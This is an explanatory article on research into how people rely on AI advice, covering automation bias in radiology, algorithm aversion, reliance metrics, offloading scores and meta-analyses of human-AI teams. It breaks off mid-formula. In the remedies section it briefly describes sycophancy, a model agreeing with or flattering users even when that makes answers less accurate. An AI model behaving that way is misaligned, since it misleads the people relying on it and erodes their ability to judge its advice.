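# Designing machine-learning models from studies of how people rely on them

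## What reliance is and why accuracy alone does not settle a model's value

Research on human reliance on AI examines whether people act on the output of machine-learning models, and whether they decide better or worse as a result. It grew out of human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, and now involves psychologists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers. This research matters in practice because many models only provide advice. When a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or a programmer reads a suggested patch, the quality of the decision depends on that person's response as well as on the model's accuracy.

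An experiment in breast imaging shows the situation in a simple form. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Beside each image stood a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks, and the radiologist then had to assign a grade. The readers believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

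| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a model's output or handing it part of a task. *Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

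*Overreliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, or delegating to it when that leads to a worse outcome. The right-hand column of the table shows its harmful effect. *Underreliance* means rejecting or ignoring an output when using it would have led to a better outcome. The middle column includes some underreliance, since all three groups gave a wrong grade to nearly one image in five even when the suggestion was correct. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting good outputs and rejecting bad ones, which requires telling them apart. Agreement with a model is weak evidence of any of these. A radiologist who enters the suggested grade may have reached it unaided, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that agreement alone does not show how the advice influenced the person.

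*Augmentation* means that a person does better with the model than alone. Every reading in the mammography experiment came with a suggestion, so its results cannot show whether augmentation occurred. *Complementarity* is a harder standard, which requires a person with the model to do better than either the person or the model alone. The table allows a rough check of this. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test images, or 70%. Weighting the table's two columns accordingly gives about 62% correct for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced. The first two groups would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. These figures describe a simulated system whose error rate the researchers chose, so the size of the drop may be quite different in a clinic.

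Researchers disagree about when following wrong advice counts as overreliance. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu describe two standards. Reliance can be graded by outcome, meaning whether the accepted answer was right, or by strategy, meaning whether the model was likely to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, an unsure person does well to follow the model, even in the rare case when it is wrong. Most experiments grade by outcome, so their counts of overreliance include some cases where following the model was reasonable.

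### Accuracy and the quality of decisions

A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions than a less accurate one. Suppose one model is right in 90 cases out of 100, but its user can't tell its errors from its correct answers. The user accepts every answer and gets 90 right. Now suppose a second model is right in only 85 cases, but its errors are easy to spot. If its user corrects ten of the fifteen errors and accepts the other answers, that user gets 95 right. Lee and See suggested that the same could happen in industrial automation, where a simpler, less capable system might sometimes serve better than a complex one because operators can understand when to depend on it.

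Strong models have also failed to improve the performance of the people who use them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study in which physicians worked through written cases. Access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. A later trial that presented information in stages found a modest improvement. So the benefit of a model varies with how it is incorporated into the work.

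As models improve, overreliance becomes less of a problem for tasks where the model is far better than its user and a rare error does little harm, since accepting every output is then a good policy. Improvement helps much less where a single error does serious harm and someone has the job of catching it, because that person gets less practice as the model gets better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that overreliance will still matter because a more capable model's convincing outputs make its errors harder to detect, and because law and society will continue to require human oversight.

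### From control rooms to algorithm aversion

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this difficulty in process plants and on flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But manual skill decays without use, and even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time. Companies install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they expect the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The most successful systems rarely need intervention, so they may need the most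 operator training.

She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even when this is not the most technically efficient approach.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways in which people and automation go wrong together. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much. *Disuse* is neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Designers often forget how rare the dangerous condition is. If it arises once in a thousand checks, a detector that never misses it but gives a false alarm in 1% of normal checks will sound about ten false alarms for each true alarm. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

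Lee and See put trust at the centre of their account of reliance. When the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See explained both kinds of failure partly by a mismatch between trust and what the automation could do. They called a good match calibration, a word that machine-learning researchers use instead for the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Their first recommendation to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also noted that operators who trusted themselves more than the system tended to keep manual control.

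Meanwhile, psychologists were asking why people reject statistical forecasts that are more accurate than human judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies. In the first, participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts and how each turned out. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. The model was more accurate in all five studies, yet participants who had seen it perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often. Across the studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human forecast, and 83% of them saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Participants lost confidence in the model after fairly small errors but mostly kept their confidence in the human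 forecaster after larger ones.

Other researchers have often cited that result as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, and they report a preference for algorithmic over human judgment. Pooled results from 76,142 participants suggest a small average aversion to algorithms (−0.21 standard deviations), with large differences between contexts (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025). MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. A designer therefore cannot assume that users will generally prefer algorithms or generally avoid them.

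### Automation bias

Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them. It produces two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines them for clinical work. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

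The mammography experiment of Dratsch and colleagues mostly concerns the first kind. A later study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, relates to the second. When the AI wrongly marked a cancer case as negative, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated less often and for less time on those cases, which suggests that the drop came partly from failing to look rather than from looking and misjudging.

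The bias can also affect one stage of a decision but not another. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, wrong AI estimates did not significantly lower the accuracy of the trainees' BI-RADS grades. But in 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate, so recording only the grades would have missed most of the harm.

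Experience sometimes protects people from being misled by a model's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable in both conditions. However, that study had only nine readers, and in the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

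### What language models changed

In all of these experiments, a person sees one piece of advice and accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models remove this single decision point. A user asks, reads, objects and asks again, and by the end the model may have shaped both the answer and how the user frames the problem. The quality of free text can also vary within a reply. A user can keep one paragraph and drop the next, or accept a model's argument but decide against its recommendation. In the latter case, it is unclear whether the user relied on the model. Passi and colleagues also note that checking a long draft takes effort, and that users often treat fluency and speed as signs of accuracy instead of checking.

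People may need feedback to spot a bad adviser, even when conversation gives them more material for judging it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, helpful assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, and a helpful record gave no advantage. Most everyday chatbot use resembles the condition without feedback, at least in that nobody supplies the right answer soon afterwards.

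People ask language models about relationships, careers and moral choices, where sometimes no agreed right answer exists. In those cases, overreliance can't be defined as accepting a wrong output. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging the outcome instead, so that a person overrelies if they rely on the model and do not achieve what they wanted. This definition also covers advice and creative work, but it is harder to apply. Someone has to establish what the person wanted, and the result of career advice may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice.

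### Remedies and the design loop

Researchers can respond to such findings by changing the model, changing the interface or training users. A change to the model alters its output, for instance through training that stops rewarding unwarranted certainty or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes answers less accurate. A change to the interface alters how and when people see the output. It may add a disclaimer, an extra click or cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they see or accept an answer. User training teaches people what a system does well and where it fails. These categories overlap, since a phrase such as "I'm not sure" can come from the model's training or from a template in the product, but they still matter for who can act. A developer's change to a model reaches every product built on it, whereas an interface change helps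 only the users of one product. User training has to reach each person, and Ibrahim and colleagues expect it to help less when the system encourages overreliance.

Choosing among these remedies takes repeated rounds of observing what people do with a model's output, explaining why they do it, changing the model, and testing it with people again. The explanation matters because the same mistake can have several causes. If radiologists look less carefully at images that the AI has marked as normal, developers can lower the threshold at which it flags a case, so that it misses fewer cancers. If trainees cannot judge the image, teaching may help more. If they grade the image correctly but then defer to the model on treatment, the interface could have them enter their plan before it shows the model's estimate.

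The last step is necessary because a sensible change can do harm elsewhere. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley identified as a common cause of disuse. False alarms also swayed the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study. Passi and colleagues warn that measures against overreliance can increase it. A reliance score can also improve when people are no better at judging the AI's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four interfaces to an AI that was right in 75% of trials. The plainest gave only overall advice, and the richest added explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The study measured appropriate reliance as the share of trials in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. This share rose from 61.8% with the plainest interface to 66.9% with the richest, but only because people followed the AI more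 often. They were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and following every suggestion would have scored 75%.

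## Measuring how people rely on a model

A person who agrees with a model may have reached the same answer without it, so researchers also need to know what the person would have decided alone. In simple tasks, they can ask for the person's answer before showing the model's advice. In programming or writing, they have to estimate what the person would have done, and in everyday chatbot use they usually have no way to observe it.

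### The judge-advisor experiment

Most experiments use a design that psychologists developed to study how people take advice from each other. The person who makes the decision is the judge, and the source of advice is the advisor. When the advisor is a model, each trial has three steps:

1. The participant studies a case and gives a first answer.
2. The model's advice appears, sometimes with an explanation.
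3. The participant gives a final answer, which may repeat the first one or differ from it.

The researchers already know the correct answer, so they can mark the first answer, the advice and the final answer as right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 studies, 20 of which collected a first answer.

Suppose that a person makes 100 decisions, each with two possible answers, and gets these results:

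| Before the advice | Decisions | What the person then does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Only the model right | 30 | Switches in 21, holds in 9 | 21 |
| Only the person right | 10 | Holds in 4, switches in 6 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Alone, the person would have been right 60 times and the model 80 times. Together they were right 75 times, so the advice helped the person, but the pair did worse than the model alone. With perfect discrimination, meaning that the person always sides with whichever of the two is right, they would have been right 90 times. Both were wrong on the other ten decisions, so choosing between their answers could not have produced a right one.

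### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions

In the example, the person ends up agreeing with the model 87 times, but in 60 of those cases the two agreed before the advice appeared. The agreement rate therefore overstates the model's influence, and it doesn't show whether the advice was right.

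The *switch fraction* leaves out the cases where the two agreed from the start:

switch fraction = switches to the model's answer ÷ decisions where the first answer differed from the advice

Here it is 27 ÷ 40, or 67.5%. This is better evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether the switches were correct. Someone who switched in 27 of the 40 disagreements could finish with anything from 67 to 87 right answers. They would get 87 if they switched only where the model was right, and 67 if they switched in all ten cases where they had been right themselves and in 17 of the 30 where the model was right.

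Numerical estimates need a different measure, because a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that only *weight of advice* extends to such tasks:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Because it uses absolute distances, a person who moves away from the advice, from 40 to 25, also gets 0.75, so researchers have to check the direction separately. An average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the participants adopted the advice and half ignored it. Like the switch fraction, weight of advice does not take into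 account whether the advice was good or bad.

### Separate ratios for good and bad advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, brought correctness into the measure with two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the person began wrong and the model was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the right answer. *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the person began right and the model was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm. In the example:

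relative AI reliance = 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70

relative self-reliance = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40

Someone who perfectly distinguishes the model's right answers from its wrong ones scores 1 on both ratios. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, so a high value on one ratio means little without the other. The person in the example switched in 70% of disagreements when the model was right and 60% when it was wrong, a small difference. A person who switched at random in 67.5% of disagreements would average 73.5 right answers, only 1.5 fewer than the 75 in the example.

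Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment with 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model normally classified 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the model. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the highlighting seems to have helped people accept right advice without helping them reject wrong advice. Participants who trusted the model more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, which suggests that trust made them follow the model more, whether its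 advice was right or wrong.

A change to an interface can also move the ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only described features of the case, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain, with intervals of about 0% to 33% for the gain and 1% to 25% for the loss. A single score would have combined the two. Similarly, the overall score in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* rose without any improvement on wrong advice, which people overrode in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

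Whether the pair beats the model also depends on how many cases of each kind there are. Schemmer and colleagues show that, for the pair to beat the model, the right answers a person keeps despite bad advice must outnumber the right answers they lose by rejecting good advice. In the example, the person keeps 0.40 × 10 = 4 and loses 0.30 × 30 = 9, so the pair gets five fewer answers right than the model. If the person still rejected nine pieces of good advice, they would have to keep their own answer in all ten cases where only they were right, and the pair would then beat the model by one answer.

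Studies calculate overreliance rates in different ways. In the example, the model was wrong 20 times and the person ended with its answer in 16 of those cases, a rate of 80%. The person began with the right answer in 10 of the 20 cases and switched to the model's wrong answer in 6, so counting only those 10 gives 60%. The formula in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* divides the same 6 mistakes by all 40 initial disagreements, giving 15%. All three rates describe the same behaviour, so comparing studies requires checking their denominators.

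### What the two-answer design misses

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the model or on themselves. This excludes 60 of the 100 decisions in the example and leaves a possible harm unmeasured. If a model confirms a doctor's wrong diagnosis, the doctor may become more certain and order no further tests, but neither ratio would change. Some researchers keep all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers, which include such cases, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found only two studies that did this.

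A more serious problem is that asking for a first answer changes the task. People who have already worked on a case are better prepared to question the advice, and they may also cling to the answer they gave. Such an experiment may therefore underestimate overreliance on a product that shows its advice immediately. Schemmer and colleagues think the change in the task could explain the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. They suggest predicting the first answer instead, using data from people who did the same task without advice. That would leave the task unchanged, but the first answer would be an estimate.

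The results also depend on who takes part. Twenty of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used novices, mostly crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Many of the tasks had little to do with their expertise. A crowd worker who loses a few cents for a wrong answer has less reason to check advice than a doctor, but a doctor may be under more time pressure. Ratios that are correct for such an experiment can therefore be poor predictors of how people rely on a model in a clinic.

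### Separating how much people rely from how well they choose

The pair in the example scored 75 but would have scored 80 if the person had always followed the model, which suggests that the person relied on it too little. Yet the person also gave up a right answer in six of ten cases, which is overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such contradictions arise because the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes how often a person follows the model with how well they choose when to follow it.

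Their framework treats the final decision as a choice between the person's first answer and the model's answer. The *reliance level* is the probability of choosing the model's answer when the two differ, so it equals the switch fraction. Guo and colleagues then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information. This requires four scores:

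| Score | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the model and always following the person | 80 |
| Benchmark | The ideal choice in each case | 90 |
| Benchmark at the person's reliance level | The ideal choice by someone who follows the model exactly as often as the person does | 87 |
| Actual score | What the person achieved | 75 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the model in the 30 disagreements where it is right, a reliance level of 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The person's level is slightly too low, at 27 ÷ 40 = 0.675. An ideal decision-maker limited to 27 switches would make them all in cases where the model was right and score 50 + 27 + 10 = 87. The person loses 90 − 87 = 3 points by relying too little and 87 − 75 = 12 points by switching in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*. They divide each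 by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 10 points here, to get 0.3 and 1.2.

They measure the losses in points because a wrong reliance level does not always lower the score much. If the person and the model were both guessing, every reliance level would lead to the same poor score, so bringing the person closer to the ideal level would not improve it.

The two losses suggest different remedies. When reliance loss is large, it may help to tell people how accurate the model is overall. When discrimination loss is large, people need help to see which of its answers to doubt. Guo and colleagues found an example of the second case in data from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Explanations of the AI's advice had not improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance.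 Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this caused very little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably have helped little.

The same calculation can show that an experiment had almost no chance of finding complementarity. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so no interface could have helped the pairs beat the AI by much.

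A third data set supports the concern that asking for a first answer affects behaviour. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation at once, and others made their own prediction first. The two groups performed similarly overall, but Guo and colleagues calculated that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal but didn't help people recognise bad advice.

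The discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker could know. The benchmark of 90 in the example assumes that something in each case reveals whether the model is right. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people might learn to spot, from random errors, which do not. If all the model's errors were random, nobody could do better than to follow it every time. The benchmark would then be 80, and the person's only failing would be relying on the model too little. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper estimate of the benchmark, which treats the right choice in each observed case as knowable. They reached the same conclusions with a lower estimate that groups similar cases. Their framework requires a choice between two answers, so it does not fit a person who averages two numbers or rewrites half of a suggested paragraph.

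### Measures for open-ended work

Someone who writes with an AI tool can borrow the structure or tone of a suggestion without copying a sentence. To measure this influence, Welzel and Vincent (2026, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*) asked 47 people to complete two writing tasks about a short story by O. Henry, with an AI suggestion in at least one of them. They then calculated how closely each text resembled the suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. Texts about the same story will overlap anyway, so the researchers also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had not seen it.

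People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts that resembled it more closely. This is evidence of influence but not of overreliance, because the researchers had made sure that the suggestions contained no errors. The effect of the format is also unclear, because the complete answer always came with an analytical task and the outline with a creative one. Either the format or the task could explain a difference in the results.

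Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tried to measure how much work people hand over to a tool. They record the keystrokes, clicks and screenshots of a session, and software divides the recording into steps, such as editing code or testing a feature. A language model then finds the steps that involved AI and replaces each one with the steps that an average user would have needed without it. If the real session had *n* steps and the imagined session without AI has *m*, the *offloading score* is:

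offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

The score is the share of steps that the AI tool saved. A session that took 150 steps but would have taken 250 without the tool scores 100 ÷ 250 = 0.40.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score with 40 freelance developers, who built web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). Other measures did not clearly separate the groups. The tools' share of the code was 0.152 in the one-hour group and 0.052 in the four-hour group (p = 0.072), and the developers' ratings of their mental load were almost the same.

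This is weaker support for the score than it seems. With only 40 people, the gap between p-values of 0.018 and 0.072 does not establish that one measure is better. A simpler measure from the same recordings, the share of steps that involved AI, also separated the groups, at 16.4% on average with one hour and 9.7% with four (p = 0.03). It requires no imagined session, so it is unclear how much the imagined session adds. The time limit may also affect the score directly. Both groups used AI in about the same number of steps (17 and 18), but the developers with four hours took more steps by hand (157 compared with 132). Extra work by hand lowers the score even if a person gives the tool the same jobs.

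The score also depends heavily on the language model's guesses. The averages imply that each step with AI replaced between five and eight steps by hand. Human raters found more than 85% of a sample of these imagined steps at least moderately plausible, and the scores stayed stable when a different model produced the steps. But a plausible list can still be too long or too short, and a beginner would need more steps than an expert. Counting steps also gives renaming a file the same weight as designing a database, which takes much more thought.

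Handing over work can be sensible, so a high offloading score does not by itself indicate overreliance. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore asked the developers ten questions about how their own programs worked. Developers with higher offloading scores understood their code slightly less well, but the correlation was very weak (−0.145). It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded the roughly 30% of participants who had handed over a lot of work and still understood their code. Removing people who do not fit a trend makes the trend look stronger, so this result needs a test with new participants. Five of the excluded participants said they had used the tool for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning the work with it in a long exchange. People who use a tool to learn may be able to rely on it heavily without losing their understanding.

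### Behavioural signs in interaction logs

The offloading score summarises a whole session. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, CHI 2026) instead looks for signs of overreliance while people work. In the study, 77 people ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip with help from a chatbot. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, and they used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. They grouped similar sequences of actions and compared them with how many of the planted errors ended up in people's work.

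People who let few errors through read the task carefully at the start and moved around the page precisely, often editing text after pasting it. Those who let many through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's answer. Some of them hesitated and asked follow-up questions but then accepted the wrong answer. Asking a follow-up question is therefore poor evidence that a user has successfully checked the answer.

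The researchers knew where the errors were, so they could check these signs against whether the errors appeared in the finished work. The signs would be less reliable as warnings in a product, because copying a whole answer is efficient when the answer is right, and someone who knows the task well may have good reason to skip the instructions. The experiment also pushed people towards reliance by requiring them to use the chatbot and setting time limits that made its help necessary. Liu and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards detecting overreliance as it happens. A useful detector would have to work for new people and tasks, and distinguish copying a wrong answer from copying a right one.

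### Scrutiny in real conversations

Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting, but they have no planted errors or marked final answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections of conversations, each paired with the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model labelled each of these replies as *checking* (asking for evidence or confirmation), *challenging* (disputing the answer or proposing another) or *accepting* (carrying on without doing either). Biswas and Lin group checking and challenging as "scrutiny", which they found in 28.7% of these replies.

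The other 71.3% does not measure how often users relied on the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives Friday as the deadline for an application, and the user's next message asks for help with the cover letter. That message would be labeled accepting, even though the user may have checked the deadline on the official website before replying, or may doubt it and plan to check later. Biswas and Lin acknowledge that the records contain no clicks on sources and no browsing elsewhere, and that users' private beliefs and later decisions remain largely unobserved. The labels also do not depend on whether the chatbot was right. A user who challenges a correct answer may be about to reject good advice, which would be underreliance.

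The labels are uncertain. One person reviewed 200 replies that the language model had labelled as checking and 200 that it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with about 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. Nobody estimated how many such replies the model had missed, so the true share of scrutiny could be higher than 28.7%. The conversations also come from people who chose to share them or agreed to their collection, and these people may differ from other users.

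Such a rate can still help a developer notice a change, such as after a new version of a model is released. But a drop in scrutiny could mean that the answers have improved or that users have stopped looking for errors. To tell which, the developer would need to check a sample of the answers for errors and compare how often users questioned the correct and incorrect ones.

Users' own reports are only a partial measure of how much they rely on a model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and their reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. To learn what users did after a conversation, researchers need data from outside it. For example, a software company could check whether developers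 later undid code that an assistant had written. This would reveal some of the mistakes that don't appear in conversation logs, although developers also undo code for unrelated reasons.

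## When people and models do better together

On average, people who use a model do better than people who work without one, but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever is better. Experiments therefore tend to find augmentation without complementarity. The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by the same three researchers, which pool the results of many experiments.

### The average result

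*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, a model alone and the two together. Few of the systems were generative, so the results mainly describe an earlier kind of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI only, with 420 papers.

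Some experiments measure accuracy and others measure speed or quality, so both analyses convert every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

g = J × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. If people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 20, a *g* of 0.53 would mean that people using the model average about 70.6. The average person using the model would then score higher than about 70% of those without it, if the scores follow a bell curve.

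| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI compared with people alone | +0.64 (370 effect sizes) | +0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The two results for 2026 describe different sets of experiments. Most of the newer papers include no test of the model alone, so only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments could show whether complementarity occurred. Researchers who test the model alone may choose different tasks from those who don't. The −0.35 also depends partly on a few extreme results. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, it became −0.20, still clearly below zero. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair when person and model perform about equally well alone, because the higher of two measured scores is partly due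 to luck.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular product because some combinations of people and models did much better than average and others much worse. For all four averages in the table, an estimated share of more than 90% of the variation between results (the statistic *I²*) reflects real differences between experiments instead of chance.

### What the better combinations had in common

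In the 2024 analysis, people and models together outperformed either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the model alone when the model was better (g = −0.54). One of the pooled papers used the same design for several tasks, with a model that was right 73% of the time. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

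Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model. Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. A person who is better than the model can match the better of the two scores by ignoring the model, but a person who is worse has to follow it almost every time to do the same. If they follow it only some of the time, their score falls between the model's and what they would have scored alone.

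The 2026 analysis only partly matches earlier findings. People gained much more over working alone when the model was stronger than they were, but there was no such advantage when they were stronger. When the person is stronger, comparing the pair with the person alone (augmentation) is the same as comparing it with the better of the two (complementarity). It is therefore unclear whether the gain of 0.46 from the earlier experiments carries over to generative AI.

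Dividing the work between people and models may help. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the model gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show an effect. The 2026 analysis found better results on both comparisons when people and models handled different parts. It also found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants, which matters because so many studies of reliance recruit them. In the same analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect.

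There is only weak evidence that these factors are causes, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested each one separately and did not correct for the number of tests. For example, if experiments with professionals also tend to divide the work, the analysis can't show which of the two made the difference.

AI agents carried out most of the 2026 analysis. They followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, and then extracted the numbers. This lets the researchers update the analysis as new papers appear, but a paper that an agent wrongly rejects never reaches the later steps. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step themselves. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in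 the 30 papers it checked. That result is still compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten, and two models can misread a table in the same way.

Gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true average gain may be below 0.53, although a second test for missing studies found none.

### Two conditions for complementarity

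A person and a model together can do better than either one alone only if they make different errors and there is some way to tell which answer to use.

The first condition sets a ceiling. If the person is wrong with probability *e*ₕ and the model with probability *e*ₘ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

probability that both are wrong = eₕeₘ + ρ√(eₕ(1 − eₕ)eₘ(1 − eₘ))

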